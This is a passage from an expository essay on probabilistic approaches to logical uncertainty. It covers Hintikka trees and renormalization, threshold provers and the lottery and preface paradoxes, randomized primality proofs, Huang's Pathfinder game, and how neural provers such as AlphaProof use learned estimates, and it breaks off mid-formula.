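This affects the valid sentence "if some individual has something above it, then some individual has something below it". The agent's initial degree of belief in it is about 1 − 2^−241. Two of the 255 survivors make the sentence false: U and a variant of U that also contains individuals with nothing above or below them. The belief falls to 1 − 2/1020, or about 0.998, as a result. At depth 3 every refinement of these two constituents fails the test, and the belief becomes 1.

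### Why the update is local

Ordinary conditioning would make the same agent almost certain that nothing exists. The constituent "Nothing exists" also starts with weight 1/4, but its only refinement at each depth is satisfiable, so the agent never refutes any part of it. Almost all the refinements of the other three constituents of depth 1 fail at depth 2, so rescaling the whole tree would put all but about 2^−247 of the agent's weight on the empty world.

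At every later depth, most refinements of the surviving constituents fail too, so without renormalization the weight on non-empty worlds would tend to 0. The prover would still be sound at each finite stage, because every satisfiable constituent would keep some weight, but in the limit the agent would be certain that nothing exists. With renormalization, "Nothing exists" stays at 1/4, because all four constituents of depth 1 are satisfiable and each keeps its weight.

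The local rule preserves the agent's starting opinions about satisfiable constituents of depth 1, whether or not there was a good reason for them, so a degree of belief of 1/4 in the empty world isn't necessarily a good one.

### What the beliefs converge to

Huang proves that the order of refutations at one depth does not affect the final beliefs. This follows from how a refutation changes the shares in the tree, where a share is the fraction of a constituent's weight that goes to one of its refinements. A refutation deletes one branch at ρ and rescales the remaining shares there, while the shares everywhere else stay the same. If the agent deletes several branches at the same point, the remaining shares end up in the same proportions whatever the order. The same argument works for refutations at different depths. The order can still change the intermediate beliefs, as it did with B and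 C.

The agent can now proceed in stages. At stage 1 it refutes every trivially inconsistent constituent of depth 1, at stage 2 every one of depth 2, and so on. Huang proves that the weights converge to an omniscient tree if the agent starts with reasonable beliefs:

- If a constituent is unsatisfiable, all its refinements at some depth are trivially inconsistent, by Hintikka's completeness theorem. Its weight is 0 from that stage on.
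- If a constituent is satisfiable, the agent never refutes it, and each update either leaves its weight unchanged or raises it. The weight can't exceed 1, so it converges to a positive number.

Huang's proof relies on the beliefs staying reasonable at every stage, which is not literally true once U has weight 0. However, full support holds at every stage, and that is enough for the proof. The limiting tree also has full support, so its derived prover is sound and complete.

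Huang proves that the agent's belief in any given sentence changes only finitely often, which is stronger than convergence. For a sentence of depth d, there are finitely many unsatisfiable constituents of depth d, so at some stage they all have weight 0. Every constituent of depth d that still has weight is then satisfiable, and always keeps at least one satisfiable refinement. Later refutations therefore only redistribute weight within each constituent, without changing its total.

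In the language of <, this point comes early for the branch in which something exists and nothing is less than itself. Of the 255 constituents that survive stage 2, 24 fail at stage 3. Each of the 24 contains an individual with something above it that is not also below it, but no individual with something below it that is not also above it, or the reverse. The other 231 are satisfiable, and each ends up with a weight of 1/924, which it keeps whatever the agent later discovers about deeper constituents.

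A program can compute an upper bound on the number of changes. Each change in a belief at depth d removes all the weight from at least one constituent of that depth, so there are fewer changes than constituents. For a sentence of depth 2 in this language, there are fewer than 2^512 changes. But as Huang notes, no program can compute the exact number. If one could, the agent could wait until all the changes had happened and check whether its belief was 1, which would decide validity.

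### When the prover endorses a sentence

If the agent starts with full support and refutes only unsatisfiable constituents, every satisfiable constituent keeps positive weight, so the prover is sound at each stage. Endorsements are also permanent, because when the belief in φ is 1, every constituent outside the normal form of φ has weight 0, and renormalization never raises a weight from 0.

Belief in a valid sentence can therefore fall before it reaches 1, but not afterwards. A false endorsement caused by a mistaken refutation is also permanent.

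The prover eventually endorses every valid sentence. Only finitely many constituents lie outside the sentence's normal form, and all of them are unsatisfiable, so the agent refutes the last of them at some finite stage. For instance, the prover endorses "if everything is less than itself, then everything has something above it" at stage 2.

This doesn't conflict with the proof that no computable agent has a sound and complete prover, because the proof applies to the agent's beliefs at each stage separately. Each missed sentence is endorsed at a later stage, but no stage covers them all, and no program can compute the limiting tree.

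No program can compute, for every sentence φ, a stage by which the prover will have endorsed φ if φ is valid. Checking the belief in φ at that stage would decide whether φ is valid, which no program can do for every sentence.

Ordinary proof search has the same properties, including that there is no computable limit on the wait. Renormalization therefore recovers exactly the sentences that proof search finds, and usually takes far more computation. The sentence about things above and below can be proved in two lines, because if x has y above it, then y has x below it. But the agent goes through the stages in order, so it endorses the sentence only after testing the astronomically many constituents of depth 3.

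### Answers that may change

The agent's stages resemble a weaker kind of decision procedure. Putnam considers machines that may change their answer any finite number of times in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965). The last answer must be correct, but there need not be a way to tell that it is the last. E. Mark Gold studied the same idea that year under the name "limiting recursion".

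Validity is an easy case. The agent answers "not valid" until the prover endorses the sentence, and "valid" from then on, so it changes its answer at most once. Putnam warns that we can never be sure such a machine has reached the right answer, even when it has. Here the warning applies only to "not valid", because the prover may still endorse the sentence later.

Questions about the beliefs themselves can require more changes. Suppose an agent is asked whether its belief in "A or B or D" will end up above 0.75. If it answers from its current belief, it says yes at 0.8, then no at 0.714, then yes at 1. Putnam singles out questions that need at most k changes, for some fixed k, whatever the input. The limit of 2^512 changes applies only to sentences of depth 2 in one language, and the limits grow with depth, so they don't give a single k for all sentences.

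Putnam also observes that trial-and-error questions are exactly those that a program could settle if it could look up the answers to a problem as hard as validity. A program with a table of those answers could construct the limiting tree without going through the stages. It would find out which constituents are satisfiable, delete all the other branches and rescale the shares.

An agent can make some "not valid" answers final by finding counterexamples. In *Elementary Logic in Linear Space*, Huang combines attempts to refute constituents with attempts to find structures in which they are true. For example, the sentence (∀x)(∃m) m < x is false in a structure whose only individual is not less than itself, so a search through small structures finds a counterexample almost at once. If the agent found a structure for each surviving constituent of some depth, it would know that its beliefs at that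 depth were final.

But a search through finite structures can't settle every case, because some sentences are true in every finite structure and false of the integers. The prover will correctly never accept such a sentence, but the search will never find a counterexample to confirm this.

### What the numbers add before the verdict

The prover's verdict at each stage depends only on which weights are 0, so intermediate degrees of belief can only be useful for what an agent does before the verdict.

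Degrees of belief could help an agent decide what to work on. An agent that wants to know whether "A or B or D" is valid needs to examine only C, because C is the only constituent with positive weight outside the sentence's normal form. If many constituents lie outside the normal form, the agent could start with those that have the most weight, since refuting them raises its belief in the sentence the most. But they may be satisfiable, in which case no refutation exists and the agent would do better to look for a counterexample.

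The agent can also make partial progress. To prove "A or D" it has to refute both B and C, and its belief rises from 0.5 to 0.714 after the first refutation and to 1 after the second. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* develops this into a kind of proof with a separate judgement for each possibility. Huang argues that a mistake about one possibility leaves the judgements about the others intact, whereas one invalid step ruins an ordinary derivation. That makes the unfinished work easier to reuse, though a single mistaken refutation can still make the final verdict wrong.

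Degrees of belief are a poor measure of how close a proof is. The belief in the sentence about things above and below was closer to 1 at the start than one stage before the endorsement. The belief in a sentence that is not valid can also stay close to 1 forever.

Hintikka's theory of information has a similar difficulty. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, Hintikka defines depth information as well as surface information. Depth information ignores possibilities that only further inference would eliminate. A valid sentence excludes no real possibilities, so its depth information is zero. If we measure surface information by the weight of the excluded constituents, the valid sentence "A or B or D" starts with 0.2, rises to 0.286 when the agent refutes B, and then drops to 0. A correct deduction has therefore made a valid sentence look more informative, which gives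 some support to Sequoiah-Grayson's rejection of the theory.

An agent that renormalizes also learns very little from each refutation. U and its variant are impossible for the same reason, and a mathematician who saw why U fails would immediately suspect the variant. But when the agent refutes U, renormalization slightly raises the variant's weight, by the same factor as the weights of the satisfiable constituents beside it. The variant keeps the extra weight until the agent refutes it separately.

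## What goes wrong when less than certainty counts as proof?

The agent that began by dividing its weight equally believed the valid sentence "if some individual has something above it, then some individual has something below it" to degree 0.998 one stage before its prover endorsed it. A threshold prover can count that degree of belief as proof, because it endorses a sentence φ whenever B(φ) ≥ t, for some fixed t below 1.

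Philosophers discuss the same idea under the name "the Lockean thesis", after John Locke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes full belief, in which a person simply believes that something is so. Belief also comes in degrees, and on the Lockean thesis, to believe a claim fully is to be confident enough of it. *A Probabilistic Semantics for Belief Logic* (He and Liu, 2021) takes "enough" to mean that the probability is at or above a fixed threshold, and gives a complete deductive system for belief in this sense.

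The lower standard allows a prover to accept falsehoods. At the stage where the agent believes the valid sentence to degree 1 − 2/1020, the constituent of the integers has weight 1/1020, so the agent believes the negation of that constituent to degree 1 − 1/1020, or about 0.999. This negation is not valid, because it is false of the integers. But the agent believes it more strongly than the valid sentence, so any threshold low enough to admit the valid sentence also admits the negation.

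### How many possibilities a threshold can tolerate

When the standard is certainty, the prover is sound if every satisfiable constituent has some positive weight, however small. A threshold prover needs more. It is sound if and only if every satisfiable constituent has a weight greater than 1 − t:

- Suppose a satisfiable constituent δ has a weight of 1 − t or less. Then B(¬δ) is at least t, so the prover endorses ¬δ, which is not valid.
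- Suppose every satisfiable constituent has a weight above 1 − t. The normal form of a sentence that is not valid leaves out at least one of them, so the belief in the sentence is below t and the prover does not endorse it.

The weights at each depth add up to 1, so if N constituents of some depth are satisfiable, at least one of them has a weight of 1/N or less. The agent then believes that constituent's negation to degree 1 − 1/N or more, although the negation isn't valid. The prover is therefore unsound for every threshold t up to 1 − 1/N.

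With < as the only predicate, all four constituents of depth 1 are satisfiable, which rules out every threshold up to 0.75. At depth 2, at least 231 constituents are satisfiable, which rules out every threshold up to 0.995.

N also grows without limit in this language. Consider finite line-ups of individuals, each less than all those after it. A sentence of depth j can state that there is a chain of j individuals, each less than the next, which is true only of line-ups with at least j members. Sentences of depth d or less can therefore distinguish the line-ups with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to d members, so each line-up makes a different constituent of depth d true. That gives at least d + 1 satisfiable constituents, so for any threshold t below 1, we can choose d large enough that no assignment of weights makes the threshold prover sound for this language.

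More logical knowledge doesn't help. An omniscient agent with full support still has to spread its weight over all the satisfiable constituents, and its threshold prover will accept the negation of a constituent whose weight is low enough. The agent may be right that this constituent is unlikely to be true in the structure it has in mind, but the constituent is true in some structure, so its negation isn't valid.

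A threshold can work when N stays small. With the one-place predicates "red" and "round", exactly 16 constituents are satisfiable at each depth from 1 onwards. Suppose an agent gives each of the 16 constituents of depth 1 a weight of 0.0625. At each greater depth, 0.06 of that 0.0625 goes to the constituent's one satisfiable refinement and the other 0.0025 goes to impossible refinements. This agent is not omniscient, because impossible constituents have a total weight of 0.04. But it believes every valid sentence to degree 0.96 or more, and every other sentence to degree 0.94 or less. With t = 0.95, its prover is both sound and complete, whereas a prover that required certainty would miss some valid sentences.

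For the language of <, we could let the threshold rise with depth, but it would have to stay above 1 minus the smallest weight of any satisfiable constituent at that depth. Since the agent can't generally tell which constituents are satisfiable, the safe choice is to use the smallest positive weight of any constituent at that depth. But then a sentence passes only if its normal form includes every constituent with positive weight, which means the agent is already certain of it.

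### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg described a problem for the Lockean thesis in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and the threshold for belief is 0.99. A person who follows the thesis believes of each ticket that it will lose, because each has a 0.999 probability of losing. The person also believes that one of the tickets will win, so these 1,001 beliefs can't all be true.

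The constituents of any one depth are like the tickets in a lottery, because exactly one of them is true in any structure. If an agent gives each of the four depth-1 constituents a weight of 1/4, and t is 0.75, the prover endorses the negations of all four. No structure makes all four negations true, even though the prover never endorses both a sentence and its negation, because the agent's degrees of belief in those two add up to 1.

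Kyburg responded by denying that a rational person who accepts two claims must also accept their conjunction. This is plausible for lottery tickets, since all but one of the beliefs that a ticket will lose are true. But it does not make the prover sound. All four constituents are satisfiable, so none of their negations is valid, and endorsing even one of them is a mistake.

David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, raises the same problem without a lottery. An author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that there is probably a mistake somewhere. Suppose the author believes each of the book's 500 theorems to degree 0.99 and treats the possible mistakes as independent. The author's degree of belief that all the theorems are correct is then 0.99^500, or about 0.007. With a threshold of 0.99, the author accepts every theorem and also accepts that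 at least one is false.

Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021) write in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs* that philosophers usually conclude that the Lockean thesis is untenable if rational agents should also believe the conjunction of their beliefs. A preface like Makinson's would suit the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to about 10,000 pages written by dozens of mathematicians. Easwaran thinks this proof almost certainly contains some invalid steps, although there is good reason to believe mathematicians could repair them.

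A prover that requires certainty avoids both paradoxes. If an agent is certain of two sentences, every constituent with positive weight belongs to both normal forms, so the agent is also certain of the conjunction. The same holds for any finite number of sentences.

### How doubt accumulates

We can measure how fast confidence is lost as claims are combined. The uncertainty of a sentence is 1 minus the belief in it. Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams showed that, for an agent that obeys the ordinary axioms of probability, the uncertainty of a conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises that entail it:

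1 − P(ψ) ≤ (1 − P(φ₁)) + … + (1 − P(φₙ))

This is because ψ can be false only when at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

Five premises with a probability of 0.99 each therefore guarantee a probability of at least 0.95 for the conclusion. A hundred such premises guarantee nothing, because their uncertainties add up to 1. This worst case occurs in a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. Each premise "this ticket will lose" has probability 0.99, but together they entail that no ticket will win, which has probability 0. For 100 equally uncertain premises to guarantee a probability of at least 0.99 for the conclusion, each would need a probability of at least 0.9999.

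Even this bound fails for an agent that is not omniscient. In the example with four constituents, A, B, C and D have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only A and D are satisfiable. The valid sentence "A or B or D" follows from no premises, so its uncertainty should be 0, but the weight on C makes it 0.2. The bound also fails with one premise. "A or B" entails "A or D", but the premise has an uncertainty of 0.3 and the conclusion 0.5.

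We can repair the bound by counting the inference itself as one more premise. A constituent outside the normal form of ψ either lies outside the normal form of some premise, or makes all the premises true and ψ false. The weight on constituents of the latter sort is exactly the uncertainty of the sentence "if all the premises are true, then ψ". So

1 − B(ψ) ≤ (1 − B(φ₁)) + … + (1 − B(φₙ)) + (1 − B(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ → ψ)).

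For the inference from "A or B" to "A or D", the extra term is the weight on B, 0.3. The bound becomes 0.6, which exceeds the conclusion's uncertainty of 0.5.

For an omniscient agent the extra term is always 0, because the implication is valid. Anyone else can doubt the conclusion of a long proof even if they are certain of every premise and every step is in fact valid. If a reader believes each of 1,000 steps to degree 0.999, the uncertainties can add up to 1, so the reader's degree of belief in the conclusion is not guaranteed to be above 0. Easwaran points out that readers of very long proofs are generally not absolutely certain that the conclusion follows.

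### Acceptance without certainty

Some philosophers have looked for rules for accepting uncertain claims that avoid the lottery paradox. Hintikka and Risto Hilpinen proposed one in 1966 for generalizations based on evidence. Suppose an observer has examined many individuals, and some were both red and round and the rest were neither. These observations refute every constituent in which either kind has no members. Four constituents remain, which differ in whether there are also red things that aren't round and whether there are round things that aren't red.

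In Hintikka's inductive logic, a constituent is a statement of which kinds of individuals exist. As the sample grows, the probability of the constituent that includes only the observed kinds approaches 1. Under the rule, the observer waits until this probability exceeds 1 − ε, where ε is at most 1/2, and may then accept any generalization whose own probability exceeds 1 − ε. Generalizations that are true in this constituent are at least as probable as it is, so they can be accepted, while those that are false in it have probabilities below ε and can't be. The accepted generalizations are therefore all true in the same constituent, so they can't contradict each other.

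This is a good defence of high probability for a scientist, who wants to know what one particular world is like. The rule does not help a prover of logical truths, because after enough observations it accepts "everything red is round", which may be true of the observed world but is not valid. Huang remarks that methods of generalization defined on constituents could be applied to Hintikka trees, but does not develop the idea.

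Under Hannes Leitgeb's stability condition, which does not depend on a sample, a set of possibilities is stable if its probability stays above 1/2 when the agent learns anything compatible with the set. When there are finitely many possibilities, a set with a probability below 1 is stable exactly when each member is more probable than everything outside the set combined. The agent picks a stable set and accepts whatever is true in every possibility in that set.

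In the four-constituent example, the smallest stable set consists of A, B and C. Its lightest member, C, weighs 0.2, more than D's 0.1. The set of A and B is not stable, because B's 0.3 only equals the total weight of C and D. An agent that uses the smallest stable set accepts "A or B or C" and everything the agent takes to follow from it, which is the same as using a threshold of 0.9. Any sentence that leaves out A, B or C has a belief of 0.8 or less, so every accepted sentence includes all three. The conjunction of any two accepted sentences therefore includes all three as well, and passes the threshold.

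The condition thus reconciles the Lockean thesis with believing conjunctions, but how much the agent can accept depends on the weights. If A, B, C and D had equal weights, no set smaller than the whole list would be stable, so the agent would accept only what it was certain of. With the original weights, the agent accepts "A or B or C", which is not valid because D is satisfiable. Soundness requires every possibility that logic allows to have enough weight, but stability requires this only of the possibilities that the agent favours.

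Huang uses near-certainty only to measure partial progress. We could test a system on a benchmark of sentences already known to be true or false, checking whether it believes the true ones to a degree above 1 − ε and the false ones to a degree below ε. (Huang's formula applies this test to the prover's verdict, which has only two values, but the test makes sense only for the degree of belief.) This wouldn't lead to unsound endorsements, because we would use the thresholds to grade the system, not to replace its standard of proof.

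The measure needs care with sentences that are neither valid nor unsatisfiable. A well-informed agent can reasonably believe (∀x)(∃m) m < x to degree 0.6, so a benchmark that labels this sentence false and sets the target belief near 0 would penalize the agent unfairly. A belief near 1 in such a sentence isn't progress towards a proof either. Huang points out that a satisfiable constituent can't be proved if another constituent of the same depth is also satisfiable, so an agent could give the constituent of the integers a weight of 0.99 without being any closer to proving it.

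### Tests that are wrong only by bad luck

A randomized primality test also gives less than certainty, but its errors come from random choices. To test whether a number n is prime, the Miller–Rabin test looks for a witness, a smaller number that stands in a certain easily checked relation to n. Only composite numbers (those divisible by some number other than 1 and themselves) have witnesses. Michael Rabin proved that if n is composite and greater than 4, more than three quarters of the smaller numbers are witnesses. The test draws k of the smaller numbers at random and reports that n is prime if none is a witness.

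If the test finds a witness, n is certainly composite. For every composite n, the probability that k draws all miss the witnesses is below 1/4^k, which is less than one in a million after ten draws. Each new draw lowers this bound, whereas running a threshold prover again changes nothing, because its output depends on fixed weights. If it accepts the negation of the integers' constituent once, it will do so every time.

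The agent's prior opinion of n still matters, but only a little. Easwaran uses Bayes' theorem to show that passing k draws multiplies the odds that n is composite by at most 1/4^k. If someone starts out thinking n has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being prime, and n passes fifteen draws, their probability that n is composite falls below one in a million.

Easwaran also contrasts the primality test with a lottery. If I know that a lottery is fair and has a million tickets, I am nearly certain that mine will lose, but I would know the same thing about the lottery if mine were going to win. The primality test is different because a prime always passes and a composite number almost never does. A threshold prover is closer to the lottery, because the agent's confidence in the negation of a constituent may come entirely from having divided its weight among many constituents. That confidence would be the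 same whether or not the constituent was satisfiable.

This comparison only makes sense for an agent that is not logically omniscient. If n is prime, an omniscient agent that accepts the axioms of arithmetic gives "n is composite" probability 0, so the probability of passing the test given that n is composite is undefined under the standard definition. A mathematician about to run the test does have an opinion about that probability.

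Whether a pass can establish a theorem is disputed. Fallis argued for probabilistic proofs in 1997. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Fallis was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics* should publish results confirmed in this way. *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (Fallis 2002) examines the goals that might explain why mathematicians insist on deductive proof.

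Fallis argues that certainty does not explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs, because they accept long deductive proofs that are more likely to contain an error than a primality test with many draws is to give a wrong answer. Mathematicians also accept proofs with gaps, which counts against the reply that a deductive proof makes its conclusion certain if nobody has made a mistake, whereas a primality test can fail through bad luck alone. For example, Kurt Gödel's first publication of his second incompleteness theorem, in 1931, only sketched a crucial part of the argument, and David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939.

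Easwaran accepts these points for the sake of argument, but objects that probabilistic proofs are not transferable, because readers have to trust the author. An author can publish the numbers that the test drew, but readers can't tell whether they were drawn at random. If n is composite, up to a quarter of the numbers below it fail to reveal this, so a dishonest author could list 100 of those. Fixing a standard list in advance, such as successive digits of π, would not always solve the problem, because the author might choose n to suit the list.

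Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can make their own random draws. An author who writes that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime, and that the Miller–Rabin test will confirm it, has told readers all they need to convince themselves. They would not repeat the author's exact steps, but readers of ordinary proofs don't always do that either. To check that 3/10 is less than 4/13, some would cross-multiply and others would compare decimals. Jackson thinks that requiring readers to use only deduction would assume that deductive proof is superior, which is the point in dispute.

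Easwaran had considered this kind of reply, and answered that readers who rerun the test get new evidence, as scientists do when they repeat an experiment, instead of following the same proof. This difference matters only if mathematicians have a good reason to want the same proof to pass from person to person, and Easwaran leaves open whether they do. The main worry was that readers would have to trust the author, and Jackson seems to be right that they don't.

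Hamami raises a separate objection in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*. Suppose we can know that n is prime because it passed the test. A prime has no witnesses, so we can deduce, and so know, that the next number we draw will not be a witness. But this resembles knowing before the draw that a lottery ticket will lose, and most epistemologists deny that probabilities alone can give us such knowledge. Hamami compares the test to drawing from an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black. After drawing many balls, all white, we have excellent reason to expect another white ball, but Hamami expects us to hesitate to say we know the next one won't be black.

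Hamami agrees with Easwaran that the test's result depends on whether n is prime, but argues that our belief about the next number does not depend on whether it is a witness. Even if it were a witness that all the earlier draws had missed, we would expect it not to be one. The objection is persuasive for those who share the intuition about lotteries, but it concerns what we should call knowledge, not how reliable the test is. A composite number still has less than a 1 in 10^60 chance of passing 100 draws.

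## Can such beliefs be learned, and how do working provers use them?

An agent that divides its weight equally among refinements has learned nothing about which constituents are possible. Huang proposes that agents learn this by playing a game called Pathfinder against themselves, as programs have done with chess and Go. The leading formal provers of 2025 and 2026 also learn from experience, but a separate program decides whether each proof is correct.

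### Pathfinder

Two players take turns, starting from ⊤. A player who receives a constituent has two options:

- Select one of its refinements, one level deeper, and pass it to the opponent.
- Challenge the constituent as inconsistent. The challenger wins if it is unsatisfiable and loses if it is satisfiable.

These rules follow Huang's prose description, not the printed table of outcomes, which gives the win to the same player whenever the constituent is inconsistent, no matter who made the challenge.

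Suppose a player selects U, the constituent in which every individual has something above it and nothing below it. The opponent can win at once by challenging. But if the opponent misses the contradiction and refines U instead, the player who selected it can challenge and win, because every depth-3 refinement of U is trivially inconsistent. A player can therefore beat a weak opponent by selecting a constituent that the player knows to be impossible.

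No strategy always wins. ⊤ is satisfiable, and every satisfiable constituent has a satisfiable refinement, so a player who could recognize satisfiable constituents would pass on only those, challenge all the others, and never lose. Both players have this strategy available, so a game between two perfect players would go on forever.

The players can also draw without any skill if the one who moves first selects "Nothing exists", which has only one refinement at each depth, and that refinement is always satisfiable. Each player can then only pass the next refinement along or lose by challenging it. A program that trained by playing itself could settle into this draw and learn nothing about other constituents, although starting games from different constituents would help.

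Huang also considered training an agent on constituents labelled as consistent or inconsistent. Somebody would have to choose those constituents, and they would not form the independent sample that this kind of training usually assumes, because refinements depend on one another. In Pathfinder, the players choose the examples as they play.

### Playing from a Hintikka tree

Huang derives a strategy from the weights on an agent's tree. When the agent receives a constituent δ, it does the following:

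1. If the refinements of δ have a total weight of 0, challenge.
2. Otherwise, challenge with probability 1 − H(δ).
3. If step 2 did not lead to a challenge, select a refinement δ′ with probability H(δ′)/H(δ).

Huang claims that an agent with an omniscient tree plays perfectly this way, but step 2 makes the claim false. Suppose the agent gives each of the four depth-1 constituents in the language of < a weight of 1/4. Whichever one it receives, it challenges with probability 3/4, and it loses when it challenges because all four are satisfiable. A weight measures belief in a constituent relative to its rivals at the same depth, but the player needs to know whether the constituent is satisfiable, and several rivals can each be satisfiable.

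Without step 2, the claim holds for an omniscient tree with full support. In that case, the agent challenges exactly the unsatisfiable constituents and selects only satisfiable ones. To decide when to risk a challenge, an agent with more ordinary beliefs must separately estimate the chance that δ is unsatisfiable.

The neural network that Huang sketches could learn such an estimate. It takes the path of constituents played so far and outputs a probability for challenging, a probability for selecting each refinement, and an estimate of the game's outcome. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a game that reaches a fixed number of moves, which counts as a draw. The hope is that the selection probabilities will approach those of an omniscient tree. But any satisfiable refinement is a safe choice, so a player can learn from these rewards to avoid impossible constituents, though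 not how to divide weight among the possible ones.

### Who judges a challenge?

The game also requires deciding which constituents are satisfiable, which no program can do in every case. Huang therefore says that the challenge move needs an oracle, an imaginary device that always gives the right answer.

A practical referee could search a fixed number of levels deeper and uphold the challenge only if every refinement at that depth is trivially inconsistent. This referee never rejects a satisfiable constituent, but it can wrongly clear an unsatisfiable one. With the two-part test, a player who challenges U loses if the referee looks only at depth 2, but wins if it looks one level deeper. Under any fixed limit, some correct challenges will lose, so players will learn to leave weight on unsatisfiable constituents that the referee cannot detect. That weight makes the derived prover miss valid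 sentences, but does not make it unsound.

Huang reports no implementation of Pathfinder and no experiment with it, and describes both as beyond the scope of the 2019 paper.

### Networks that are never certain

Even a well-trained network would make a poor derived prover. Networks usually turn their raw scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

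An exponential is always positive, so every refinement gets a positive share of its parent's weight. The tree therefore has full support, and its derived prover is sound. But because no weight is 0, the prover endorses only the few sentences it would endorse if the agent had divided its weight equally.

Training does not change which sentences the prover endorses, because no weight ever reaches 0 in exact arithmetic. Training might reduce the weight on U from 0.001 to a billionth, but the agent would still believe "if some individual has something above it, then some individual has something below it" only to degree 0.999999999.

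Accepting a degree of belief of 0.999999999 as proof would lead to the same false endorsements as a threshold prover. Rounding small weights to 0 has the same problem. Suppose the agent has refuted the 24 impossible constituents that renormalization removes at depth 3, and the 231 satisfiable ones beside them each have weight 1/924, about 0.0011. If the agent rounds every weight below 0.002 to 0, it deletes all 231, including the constituent of the integers, and the prover endorses a sentence that is false of the integers. A smaller cutoff only postpones the mistake, because the number of satisfiable constituents grows without limit as depth increases, and some of them eventually fall below any fixed cutoff.

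32-bit arithmetic also automatically rounds a softmax output to exactly 0 once its score is about 104 below the highest score. An output function designed to produce exact zeros would be no safer, because each zero would still depend on the network's guess.

Huang's condition is that an agent should set a weight to 0 only when it knows the constituent is inconsistent. A network could satisfy this if a mechanical test set all the zeros and the network only divided the remaining weight. The verdict would then depend entirely on the test. The network would suggest which constituents to test first, and a bad suggestion would waste time but not cause a false endorsement.

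### Grouping constituents to save space

Such a network would still have to handle far too many constituents, 2^512 at depth 2 with a single two-place predicate. Huang therefore groups constituents and gives each group one weight.

An agent can form groups by ignoring some kinds of individual. The sentence (∀x)(∃m) m < x is true exactly when 32 of the 512 kinds have no members. An agent that tracks only those 32 kinds has 2^32 groups, about four billion. The sentence's normal form is a single group, the one in which all 32 kinds are empty. The agent could therefore merge all the other groups into one and express the sentence with two weights.

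This saving makes the prover incomplete. Suppose an agent ignores several kinds of individual, including the kind that U contains and the kind that the integers contain. U and the constituent of the integers both leave every other kind empty, so the agent puts them in the same group. The valid sentence about things above and below is false in U and true in the constituent of the integers. To become certain of the sentence, the agent would have to rule out U, but it can never rule out a group that contains the constituent of the integers. As long as the two stay together, the prover will never endorse the sentence, however long it reasons.

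The prover remains sound if every group with a satisfiable member has positive weight and the prover counts a group towards a sentence only when the whole group lies inside the sentence's normal form. Counting partial overlaps could make it unsound. If all constituents were in one group, for example, it would accept every sentence whose normal form had any members.

A grouping loses nothing essential if no two satisfiable constituents share a group. Putting every constituent in its own group meets this condition and is computable, but it saves no space. It is a trivial exception to Huang's statement that no such grouping is computable. No program can compute, for every depth, a grouping with exactly one satisfiable constituent in each group, because counting the groups would give the number of satisfiable constituents, which is uncomputable.

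Since it is hard to choose a good grouping in advance, Huang proposes a variant of the game called Trailblazer, in which players choose the grouping as they play. They pass groups to each other, and a challenge succeeds only if every member of the group is unsatisfiable. Besides selecting and challenging, a player may split a group into smaller ones and continue with one of them. Play can start with a single group containing everything, and a program needs to make finer distinctions only where players have split a group. Huang leaves open whether this would be efficient enough to train a useful prover.

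### AlphaProof

Working provers do not use the list of constituents. Many of them write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The prover works on a state, which is the current assumptions and the goals still to prove. It changes the state by applying tactics, small programs that carry out a step of the proof. When no goals remain, Lean's kernel checks the complete proof.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which repeats the following steps until it finds a proof or runs out of time:

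1. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the state, suggests tactics, and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be.
2. Lean tries the tactics, which either fail or lead to new states.
3. A search program uses the network's estimates to decide which state to work on next.

The value estimates how many proof steps remain, not the probability that the statement is true. Training subtracts one point for each tactic, so a value of −12 predicts about 12 more steps. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the value counts only the longest branch. If one part needs five more steps and the other nine, the value is −9, not −14.

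The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. After that it learned mainly from its own attempts. Provers have no single starting point from which they can reach every problem, whereas chess always starts from the same position and Pathfinder from ⊤. A language model therefore translated about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations may have been inaccurate, but each was still a definite statement to practise on. AlphaProof tried to prove some statements and disprove others, chosen at random. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's machine-learning chips running for 20 days.

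Training made the search much more efficient. The final version of AlphaProof solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in a test set with only 300 simulations per problem, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. Increasing the computation from two TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variants of the problem and trained on them, which added another 15 percentage points but could take hundreds of TPU-days per problem. At the 2024 IMO, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems after days of computation.

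The kernel was the same throughout, so the early and late versions were equally sound. They differed only in how many proofs they found. However confident the network is, Lean won't accept a false step, and a bad estimate can only send the search in the wrong direction until time runs out. ("Sound" here means that the prover endorses only what follows from Lean's axioms, which go beyond pure logic.)

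Positive outputs are also useful in a search that samples its steps, because a tactic with a small positive probability still has some chance of being tried. In a derived prover, by contrast, even a tiny weight on U blocks a valid sentence.

### Bad estimates and missed theorems

Other provers use estimates that look more like degrees of belief. In *VERITAS* (2026), a component called the Critic gives each state s a value V(s) between 0 and 1. The search compares the available states by adding a bonus to this value. For a move from s to a later state s′, the score is

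V(s′) + c√(ln(nₛ + 1)/(1 + nₛ′)),

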